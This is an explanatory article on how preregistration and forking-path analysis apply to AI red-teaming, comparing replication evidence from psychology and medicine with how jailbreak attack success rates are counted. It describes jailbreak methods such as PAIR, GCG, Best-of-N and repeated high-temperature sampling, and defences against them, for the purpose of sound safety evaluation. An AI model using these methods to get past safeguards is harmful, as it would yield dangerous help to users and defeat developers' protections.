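# Preregistration and forking paths in AI red-teaming and safety evaluation

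## What are forking paths, and what does a red-teaming study report?

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it to find out how it can be made to do things its developers want it to refuse. The name comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy, and it reached AI through cybersecurity, according to the Georgetown University policy centre CSET (2025). Many red-teaming studies summarise their findings as a percentage, such as an attack succeeding on 69% of the harmful requests, or a defence reducing that figure to zero. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items that many groups share, let researchers compare models, attacks and defences by such percentages.

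Each percentage depends on dozens of decisions: which requests to include, how long to let the attack run, what counts as success. Researchers can make many of these decisions after the first results are in, and may then favour the answer they hoped for, often without noticing. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this the garden of forking paths. Researchers in medicine and psychology faced the problem first, and their best-known response is preregistration, a public, time-stamped commitment to hypotheses, methods and analyses before the data exist. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) urges researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI systems to adopt it too.

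### One study from start to finish

Red-teaming studies often use three public collections of harmful requests. AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 500 short harmful instructions. Because so many are near-duplicates, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used a subset of 50 in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful "behaviours", 400 in text and 110 with images. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 misuse goals, a little over half of them new and the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition.

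The first experiments on JailbreakBench are a useful example of a red-teaming study. The benchmark's 100 goals include designing a phishing email that tricks people into giving up their passwords. The target was Vicuna-13B, an openly available chat model. Chao and colleagues attacked it with PAIR, in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt in response. They ran 30 parallel streams of up to three rounds each. PAIR uses only the target's text output and has no access to its internals. This restriction is part of the study's threat model, which states the attacker's aims, knowledge, access and resources. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. In this study it was another language model, Llama-3-70B, with written instructions. It marked 69 of the 100 goals as achieved, so the attack success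 rate (ASR) was 69%.

To test defences, the team took the prompts that PAIR had found against the undefended model and sent them again with a defence in place. SmoothLLM, which makes several randomly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority of the replies, reduced the ASR to 55%. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks statistically unlike ordinary language, left it at 69%, as one might expect, since PAIR writes fluent prompts. The ASR was 0% with Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains.

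The 0% result does not show that the model is safe, because an attack that combines a hand-made template with random search still reached 24% on the same model with the same defence. The prompts also weren't designed with knowledge of this particular defence, as they would be in an adaptive attack. Chao and colleagues state that re-used prompts give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. CSET notes more generally that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does.

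A model can also get a low ASR by refusing too readily, and one that refuses everything would score 0%. The team therefore added 100 harmless requests on matching topics. Undefended Vicuna refused 9% of them. Llama-2, against which PAIR had scored 0%, refused more than 60%.

It isn't obvious what the 69% estimates. Statisticians call the quantity that a reported number stands for its estimand. Here the estimand might be Vicuna's weakness against PAIR at exactly these settings, against PAIR in general, or against any serious attacker. Nguyen and colleagues sort the choices behind an ASR into three groups: how the evaluator defines success, how the researchers configure the attack and how many tries they allow it, and how the target model generates its answers. They note that ASR is usually the share of goals for which at least one try succeeds, not the share of answers that succeed.

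### Choices that follow the data

Chao and colleagues published their prompts and settings, and nothing suggests that they chose any of them to favour a result. But a team running a similar study for the first time might have to make several decisions along the way. If some of the target's answers break off midway, the team could allow longer ones. If a few goals are so vague that the judge passes almost anything, it could drop them. If the attack does poorly with three rounds of rewriting and the budget allows five, it could add two more. There is usually more than one sensible choice, and the team chooses after seeing the ASR so far. Common practice offers little guidance. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups across ten earlier papers on automated red-teaming, and the permitted length of the answer alone could change an ASR by up to 30%.

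Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices in design, analysis and reporting "researcher degrees of freedom". One of their examples is the treatment of outliers in reaction-time experiments. In roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found authors discarding responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or by various percentages and standard deviations. An author could justify any of these cut-offs because none was wrong. Machine learning researchers face additional temptations, such as tuning their own attack for weeks and the rival attack for an afternoon, reporting only the random seed with the best result, or leaving out the part of a benchmark where their method did badly.

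Two ways of abusing this freedom are p-hacking and hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing. P-hacking means adjusting the variables, the data or the statistical test until the p-value is low enough to count as "significant". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and by convention researchers in many fields call a result significant when it is below 0.05. *Prompt-Hacking*, a 2025 paper on language models as research tools, draws a close parallel between p-hacking and adjusting the wording of prompts until a model gives the desired result. HARKing means presenting an idea that came from the data as though it had come before them. For example, a red team would be HARKing if it tried an attack on ten categories of harm, found that it worked best on requests for code, and then opened its paper with a theory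 of why code should be the weak spot.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a result can be compromised even if the researcher didn't try analyses until one worked, and they regretted having written of "fishing expeditions" themselves. A researcher may perform only one analysis, in good faith, but would have performed a different and equally reasonable one had the data come out differently. In their notation, a test statistic T depends on the data y and on a set of choices φ, which covers exclusions, codings and comparisons. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes T(y; φ), while one who makes the choices while looking at the data computes T(y; φ(y)), although both run only one test.

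Gelman and Loken's most vivid example is a 2013 study which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. The researchers insisted that they had set out to test only that hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But a difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fit the theory. The study compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest, and either rule would have looked like standard practice to the researchers using it.

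Running only one test does not protect against forking paths. Suppose that fertility has no effect on either colour, and that the red and pink comparisons are independent and equally noisy. A researcher looks at the averages, sees a bigger gap in pink, and tests only pink. Her chance of a false positive, a "significant" result where there is no effect, is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if she had tested both colours and reported the stronger result, because she used the data to choose which colour to test. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, restates the idea in terms of replications: a researcher who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample would leave it untransformed in another where it was not skewed, and the path not taken counts as a further test.

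A p-value is a claim about what would have happened with other data, so anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about what they would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken concede that it sounds paradoxical to fault people for analyses they never ran. They have more sympathy for the researcher who answers "we found what we found". That answer is honest, but it means the study is exploratory analysis, which looks for new claims, and can't be treated as confirmatory analysis, which tests a claim fixed in advance.

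They also say that forking paths do most harm where effects are small, samples are small and measurements are noisy, and that they would not matter much with large real differences and plenty of data. By that standard, forking paths are not a concern for the fall from 69% to 0% with Erase-and-Check, though an adaptive attacker might still weaken that result. They are a concern for the fall from 69% to 55% with SmoothLLM. If one treats the two figures as coming from separate sets of 100 goals, the gap is only about twice its standard error. Comparing the results goal by goal would probably make the estimate more precise, but a few discretionary exclusions could create or erase a gap of this size.

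### How far chance can carry a result

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across twenty such tests, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Tests on the same data overlap, which lowers the figure, so Simmons and colleagues used simulation. They generated random data for experiments with no effect, starting with 20 observations in each group, and analysed each sample the way a flexible researcher might. A sample counted as a false positive if any of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level. They drew 15,000 samples for each situation.

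| What the imaginary researcher was free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Choose between two correlated outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 showed nothing | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Drop or keep one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Choose the outcome and add observations | 14.4% |
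| Choose the outcome, add observations and control for gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The last row describes someone who uses every one of these freedoms and always finds the analysis that "works". It shows how quickly ordinary-looking choices compound, but it doesn't estimate how many published findings are false.

Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated this with a real experiment. Students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard a control song (p = 0.040). The write-up was truthful but left out a third song, other questions the students were asked, and the fact that the team had checked the results after about every ten participants without deciding in advance when to stop. Without an adjustment for the age of the participants' fathers, the p-value was 0.33. The paper blames ambiguity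 about the right analysis combined with the desire for a significant result, not malice.

Much red-teaming research reports no p-values, and Nguyen and colleagues expressly make no claim of statistical significance, but selecting the best result still distorts the estimated ASR. Suppose a team tries twelve settings of an attack on 100 prompts, and all twelve are equally good, each with a true ASR of 50%. The observed rates will vary around 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. The highest of twelve independent draws from a normal distribution is expected to be about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting will show an ASR of about 58% on average.

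If the team compares that setting with a single run of a rival attack whose true ASR is also 50%, its own attack will appear to lead by eight points on average. This false lead is under three points with 1,000 prompts and more than eleven with 50. It is smaller when the same prompts are easy for every setting, because the settings' scores then rise and fall together. A developer can make the opposite mistake by trying twelve useless adjustments to a filter and keeping the one with the lowest ASR. The developer will then report an ASR of about 42% and believe that the filter has improved.

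In practice, some settings also work better than others. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran the PAIR attack against Mistral-7B on 100 HarmBench prompts, with three prompt templates and one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The best of the nine combinations had a 69% success rate, while the average was 39.7%. Most of that gap is real, because more rounds help. The average across templates rose from 20% with one round to 59% with three. At three rounds, the best template was ten points above the average of the three, and chance would account for about four of those points. The same template also came first at every number of rounds, on this model and on a second one, so it probably is better. But a reader who sees only the 69% cannot tell how much of it is due to chance, or know that the other eight combinations did worse.

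### Four borrowed remedies

The twelve-settings example helps to tell the main remedies apart, because each of them interferes with it at a different point.

Under preregistration, the team would name one setting, one judge and one way of counting before the first run. The expected result would then be the correct 50%. Preregistration guards against p-hacking, HARKing and forking paths. The team may still explore the other eleven settings if it labels that work exploratory. Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results.

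In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before the results exist. This removes the motive to hunt for a better result, because a result of 50% is as sure to be published as one of 58%. It also counters the habit of leaving disappointing studies unpublished, which preregistration alone does not prevent.

With a locked test set, the team could try all twelve settings on practice prompts and then measure the winner once, on prompts that the organisers had withheld and that the team may use only under fixed rules. The lucky eight points would vanish on the new prompts. Locking guards against adaptive overfitting, where people use a test set's results to guide later choices and scores rise on that set without equal gains elsewhere. It also guards against contamination, where a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. Mazeika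 and colleagues partly locked HarmBench by splitting it into 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and forbidding anyone to tune attacks or defences on the 410. But the whole collection is public, so the rule works only if people follow it.

Multiverse analysis reports the results of every reasonable version of an analysis. The team would publish all twelve rates, perhaps as a specification curve, a plot that orders the results by size and shows the choices behind each. This is meant to prevent selective reporting of one path among many. Readers would see twelve results scattered around 50%, with the 58% at one end.

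## Did preregistration and registered reports improve psychology and medicine?

Registered reports probably helped. In psychology, they contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. The evidence for preregistration alone is weaker, partly because many researchers wrote vague plans or departed from them without saying so. All the comparisons are observational, because either researchers chose whether to register or a rule took effect for everyone at about the same time. Other differences between the studies may therefore explain part of any gap.

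### How many findings held up

The case for reform in psychology rests largely on attempts to repeat published experiments. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 such attempts, by 270 authors, to repeat experiments from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. For each experiment, the replication team picked a single key result before collecting data, sent its plan to the original authors for comment, and registered the plan publicly. The share of statistically significant results fell from 97% in the original studies to 36% in the replications, and the average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

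A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The second team may have missed a real effect or changed something that mattered. Effects that were published because they looked large should also shrink when retested, as would the lead of the luckiest of the twelve attack settings. The success rate also depends on how success is measured. The teams that repeated the studies judged that 39% of the findings replicated. When the analysts pooled the old and new data, 68% were significant, but that method assumes that the original results were unbiased.

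A larger project had similar results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers from 54 journals, and 49% of them replicated by the usual test of significance. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Thirteen ways of scoring success gave rates between 29% and 75%.

These projects measured the problem. Testing whether registration reduces it requires comparing registered and unregistered studies, and medicine has the longest record.

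### Compulsory registration of medical trials

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry for trials of treatments for serious diseases, as Kaplan and Irvin (2015) recount in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. Within a few years, many major medical journals required registration for publication. The registry opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. One purpose of such registries is to keep unwelcome results from disappearing, by at least showing which trials exist. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites evidence that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, but only 48% of negative ones.

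Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure used to judge a treatment. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

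Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, almost half could have reported a success, close to the rate in the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several rival explanations. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results if it had any effect. But routine heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add, and the funding agency had become more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore make no causal claim.

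The dates are another reason for caution, because 18 of the 25 later trials in their own list were first funded before 2000, the oldest in 1991, so many must have registered after they had started. Maziarz also notes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that registrants did not at first have to give any information about the primary outcome or the analysis. Naming an outcome late can still prevent investigators from switching it when they write up their results, but it is a weaker safeguard than a plan made before the data are collected.

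Registration also restrains researchers only if someone compares the registry entry with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorse CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows investigators to change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change. The investigators correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes they had specified before the trials began. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial.

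The COMPare team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials that breached the standard. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, and the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report.

These are counts of breaches, and Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether a switch had changed a trial's conclusion. They cite an earlier review of studies that looked at this, in which switching favoured significant results in half the trials. So registration did not stop investigators from switching outcomes, but it let outsiders catch them, though checking each trial took one to seven hours' work.

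### Voluntary preregistration in psychology

In 2015 the journal *Psychological Science* began to put a badge on papers with a preregistered study, but nobody reviewed the plans. In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked all 38 plans behind the papers that had earned the badge by November 2017. They had to set 11 aside, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basics such as a sample size or a statistical analysis.

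Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. Each of the remaining 24 had at least one deviation that its authors did not fully disclose. These deviations most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies), both among the choices Simmons and colleagues had warned about. Claesen and colleagues did not count a deviation when a plan was too vague to show whether the study had departed from it, so the true number may be higher.

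Some deviations from the plan were harmless. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and said so. Other deviations can improve a study, such as switching tests when the data violate an assumption of the planned one. But readers can judge the reason for a change only if they know about it. Maziarz cites a finding that reports of about half of preregistered psychology experiments omitted at least one planned hypothesis.

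*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 ordinary ones on similar topics from the same years. The share of positive results was almost the same, averaging 69% per preregistered study and 68% per ordinary one. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36, but chance could explain that difference.

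Preregistered studies did tend to be better planned. In 55% of them, researchers had calculated how many participants they needed to detect the effect they expected, compared with 23% of those that weren't preregistered. The median sample was also larger, at 216 people compared with 116. It is unclear whether preregistration caused these differences, because conscientious researchers may be more likely to preregister.

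The absence of a difference in positive results is also inconclusive. For preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted the results that matched a registered hypothesis. Ordinary studies had no such list, so they counted nearly every test in the results section, including some that may not have been meant to test a hypothesis. They think this lowered the figure for ordinary studies. If so, it may have hidden a real difference.

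### When the journal decides before the results exist

Registered reports remove the journal's preference for positive results and leave authors less room to change their plans than a preregistration badge does. Authors submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes while the study can still be changed. If the journal accepts the submission in principle, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the agreed methods. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, later changes can only be minor and need the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

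Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea of registered reports to the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which introduced a version in the mid-1970s. They compared papers from seventeen years of that journal and found circumstantial evidence that the practice had reduced questionable research methods.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) made the best-known modern comparison in *An Excess of Positive Results*. They looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. That hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The table below compares this study with the one by van den Akker and colleagues and two others that they cite, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues.

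| Comparison | Form of registration | Results counted | Positive with registration | Positive without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both forms | First result on the main question | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both forms | All formally stated hypotheses | 48% | 66% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration only | All hypotheses, or nearly all tests | 69% | 68% |

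The four figures in the last column all describe ordinary psychology papers, but they range from 66% to 96% depending on how results are counted. A paper's first hypothesis is often the one its authors most want to confirm, and the method behind the 96% also treats partial support as a success.

The gap between 44% and 96% does not come from how hypotheses were counted, because Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis of each paper in both groups. Selection might explain some of the gap, but it would have to be very strong to explain all of it. Researchers may choose registered reports when they expect a null result or want to replicate a finding they doubt, and such replications often fail. Reviewers may also have improved the designs. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that the format reduced publication bias, false positives or both.

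*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity, although accepting papers before the results exist might have led journals to publish duller ones.

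### A success story and its retraction

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published what looked like direct evidence that the reforms worked. *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported on 16 new findings from four laboratories, which had spent six years discovering effects and then repeating the experiments, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. According to the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog, 86% of the replications were significant in the expected direction, and the effects averaged 97% of their original size. The paper's authors included Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, and the head of the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration.

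Bak-Coleman and Devezer sent the journal a critique, and after an investigation of more than seven months, the journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who served as a reviewer in the investigation, quotes the journal's reasons. The authors had misstated the hypotheses they set out to test, and had said they preregistered the analyses behind the paper's main claim when they had not. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported both data and analyses incompletely. In a comment under the post, someone who writes as one of the critics says the project began as a study of the "decline effect", in which findings shrink as researchers repeat them.

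Jessica also found it unclear which findings the headline replication rate referred to, because the authors sometimes used "original discoveries" to mean effects from their pilot studies and sometimes effects from the larger studies that followed. They claimed to have preregistered the pilots, but she could find plans for only a handful.

None of this shows that the practices fail, but even taken at face value, the study could not have shown that they work, because all four laboratories used all of them at once and there was no comparison group without them. The case is better evidence of the need for checking, since a reader of the paper alone would have believed that the main analyses followed a registered plan. Outsiders had to use the project's public files to discover that they did not.

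In a comment on Jessica's post, Gelman pointed out that many published papers have similar faults and that journals rarely retract them. He thinks preregistration can improve good science but cannot make bad science good.

### Can a plan make up for weak theory?

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, first circulated as "Preregistration is redundant, at best", that a statistical test can only be as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. They think this link is usually poor in psychology. If someone guesses an experiment's result at random and happens to be right, that gives no reason to trust their next prediction, even if the first had been publicly registered.

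A strong theory determines which comparisons to make, so it leaves few analysis paths to choose from. If the theory is strong, Szollosi and colleagues see nothing wrong with explanations developed after seeing the data, provided that researchers then test them as rigorously as any others. They also doubt that writing a plan improves a theory, since it may make researchers think more without teaching them to think better. They worry that journals will treat registration as a sign of quality, even though anyone can register a bad study.

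The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers answered the draft almost sentence by sentence on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*. He agreed with much of it, including that preregistration does not compensate for weak theory. But he gave preregistration a narrower purpose, which is to stop researchers from testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. He challenged the critics to name one theory in psychology that leaves no room for alternative analyses. He noted that astrophysicists have much stronger theories and still hide results from their analysts until the analysis is fixed.

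BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, similarly argued that a theory would have to be extraordinarily strong to settle how to construct each outcome measure, what to do with outliers and how to treat missing data. It added that the case for preregistration may be stronger for its own work, which tests whether a government programme achieves its aim rather than whether a theory is true. Most red-teaming studies are also practical tests of this kind. *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025), a talk at a conference on improving psychological research, argues that few people have the time or skill to recognise a strong theory, and that preregistration can help them recognise one.

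The replies seem right about bias, which can distort a test of any theory, good or bad. But the critics are right that preregistering a plan does not make a measurement meaningful. If a team registers a study that uses an unreliable judge, the attack success rate it reports will still be unreliable.

Maziarz raises an objection that would apply even to a perfect plan. Small changes in design can alter a result, and journals reward findings that depart from the existing literature. Researchers can therefore register whichever design seems likely to produce such a finding, a practice he calls "pre-hacking". The literature would then fill up with conflicting results even if every team kept to its plan. The temptation to pre-hack is greater when a trial run costs almost nothing, as is often the case with AI models.

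### Where the practices worked

Preregistration seems to work when the plan is detailed. Maziarz cites a 2024 study by Brodeur and colleagues, who compared economics field experiments with and without a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the statistical analysis in advance, and concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can reduce p-hacking. But researchers can't register choices they don't know they are making. Van Drimmelen and colleagues, whom Maziarz also cites, observed researchers working on a registered trial in the Netherlands and saw them make some decisions without considering that there were alternatives.

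For medical trials, a short registry entry may be less useful than a full protocol. In the COMPare sample, a pre-trial protocol was publicly available for 19 of the 22 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and investigators reported 27 of their 28 primary outcomes correctly. No such protocol was available for the eight trials in the *British Medical Journal* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*, where investigators reported only 5 of 13 correctly. Eight trials are too few to establish that full protocols are more useful, and investigators in the *New England Journal* trials still reported fewer than half of their secondary outcomes correctly.

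Registered reports rely less on authors to follow their plan, because an editor holds the plan and can refuse a paper that departs from it. They require more of the journal, which has to find reviewers before there are any results and then publish the paper even if the result is null. Authors also need a question they can state precisely before they start, since reviewers have only the question and the method to judge.

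## How much can an attack success rate change with the way it is counted?

The number of attempts alone can more than double an attack success rate. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model. The attack achieved 43.5% of the harmful goals within five attempts and 96% within a hundred. Both figures are correct, but comparing either one with a rival attack's figure from a different number of attempts means very little. The gap between 43.5% and 96% would not shrink if the team tested more prompts, unlike the eight points due to luck in the twelve-settings example.

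### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken an ASR to a survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors use survival among trial patients to estimate survival in a much larger group. Comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one would unfairly favor the new drug, however many patients took part.

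The threat model specifies the conditions under which the attacker works, a success criterion and a goal distribution. The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful, and the goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the tester cares about. No study has direct access to either, so researchers use a judge in place of the criterion and a list of prompts in place of the population.

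Two ASRs can support a claim that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each ASR measures its own quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these requirements conceptual coherence and measurement validity. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's would violate measurement validity even if the two quantities were comparable.

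Comparisons between categories of harm often don't make sense. A paper may report that a model is weaker on adult content than on hate speech, but unless someone has matched the prompts for difficulty, the adult content prompts may simply have been harder. The comparison would make sense if the prompts in each category were a sample of what users actually ask.

Most of the trouble comes from the rule that turns many verdicts into one rate, which Chouldechova and colleagues call aggregation. Suppose a model is tested on a long list of harmful goals. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success on half of the goals and a 2% chance on the other half. Attempts are independent, and the judge never errs. The model's ASR could be any of the following.

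| Counting rule | ASR |
|---|---|
| One attempt per goal | 26% |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 59% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 93% |
| Success in all of 10 attempts | 0.05% |
| Successful attempts as a share of all attempts, if the tester leaves each goal after the first success | 4% |

The last figure is low because difficult goals use up most of the attempts. An easy goal takes 2 attempts on average and a difficult one takes 50, so there are 2 successes in every 52 attempts.

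Some studies report success rates per attempt. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, tested 13 leading models with 464 participants, who made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. Dziemian (2026) reports success rates over all those attempts and notes that participants succeeded against every model at least once. A per-attempt rate depends on how long people kept trying after a failure, so it isn't comparable to a percentage of goals achieved.

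The label on an attack success rate does not always show which counting rule the researchers used. Chouldechova and colleagues found one paper that used "Top-1" for the share of goals on which any of several attack templates worked, and another that used it for the success rate of the single best template across all goals. They also found that definitions were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation.

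### One response against the best of 392

Their main case is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Meta's chat model Llama 2 13B. The established attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. Huang's team ran the search for 500 steps, used the final string to generate one response per prompt, and reported an ASR of 31%. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model selected the most harmful-looking response to each prompt, and the judge assessed only that one, which gave an ASR of 89%.

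Because of that selection, the 89% is close to the share of goals for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded. In a rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate was only slightly lower when the judge saw just the responses selected by the scoring model than when it saw every response.

The effect of so many attempts is easy to work out. Suppose that each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

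1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 0.01, the model refuses 99 times out of 100, but the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is about 98% (1 − 0.99^392). After only 69 attempts, a success is slightly more likely than not. A method could therefore reach an 89% attack success rate on prompts where the model refused nearly every attempt.

The 31% and the 89% are not enough to tell whether Generation Exploitation is a weaker or stronger attack than GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would take 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its search and count a goal as achieved if any of them worked.

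They tested Huang's explanation for the high rate, that some generation settings make models more vulnerable, by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at each of the 49 settings. The single-attempt ASR stayed at around 20% at nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures (temperature is how random the model's choice of words is). But the at-least-once ASR rose steadily with temperature.

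These results are compatible because the average doesn't show how the chance of success varies between prompts. At higher temperatures, some prompts that had often succeeded did so less often, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. A prompt that goes from 0% to 2% adds very little to the single-attempt rate, but its chance of at least one success in 49 attempts goes from 0% to 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the ASR rose because varied answers were combined with a rule that counts the best of many attempts, not because of the settings alone.

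### Plain repetition as a baseline

If repetition alone can raise the ASR this much, an attack should have to beat repetition before anyone calls it effective. Many studies use a much weaker baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large comparison by Junjie Chu and colleagues, who tested 17 attacks on eight models. Each attack had about 50 attempts per goal, and one success was enough. The baseline, the harmful request without any attack, had one attempt. On Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in the study, the baseline ASR was 31% and the best attack reached 88%.

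Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of the same 160 requests, unaltered, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack's success rate is 57 percentage points above the original baseline but about five points above this repeated sampling. Most of the other attacks had scored below 60% on this model, which is worse than repeating the unaltered requests.

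The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. The temperature was also unusually high, and repetition might succeed less often at an ordinary setting. Many of the requests were not dangerous, so the 83% does not mean that Llama 2 gave dangerous help with most of them. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with the ten requests under "political activities" would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly in seven, and clearly not in two. The rerun is good evidence that the original baseline was too weak, but little evidence of how safe the model is.

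*Fair ASR*, by He and colleagues, provides broader support for the repetition baseline. It tested eleven attacks on the same five models, using 200 HarmBench requests. The crudest automated attack, Best-of-N, randomly changes the prompt and tries again. With up to 100 attempts, its success rate averaged 81.3%, higher than for six of the seven attacks that use a second language model to write their prompts. On GPT-4o, however, it reached only 54.5%, while TAP, which searches through a branching tree of prompts, reached 85%.

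### Rankings that cross

The number of attempts allowed can also determine which attack has the higher success rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, Best-of-N, the attack in the opening example, trailed TAP by 43.5% to 60.5% after five attempts but led it by 96% to 91.5% after a hundred. The inventors of either method could report an honest comparison in which theirs came first.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that randomly alters letters did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They attribute this to how p varies across prompts. Repetition greatly helps an attack that has a small chance of success on every prompt, but does not help one that succeeds reliably on some prompts and never on the rest.

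The spread of p also makes it harder to predict the ASR after a thousand attempts from the results of a hundred. Feng and colleagues tried the obvious method, which is to estimate p separately for each prompt and put the estimates into the formula above. Across three attacks, two target models and two judges, the predictions missed the true ASR by 12 percentage points on average. In one case, the prediction was 77% and the true ASR was 93%.

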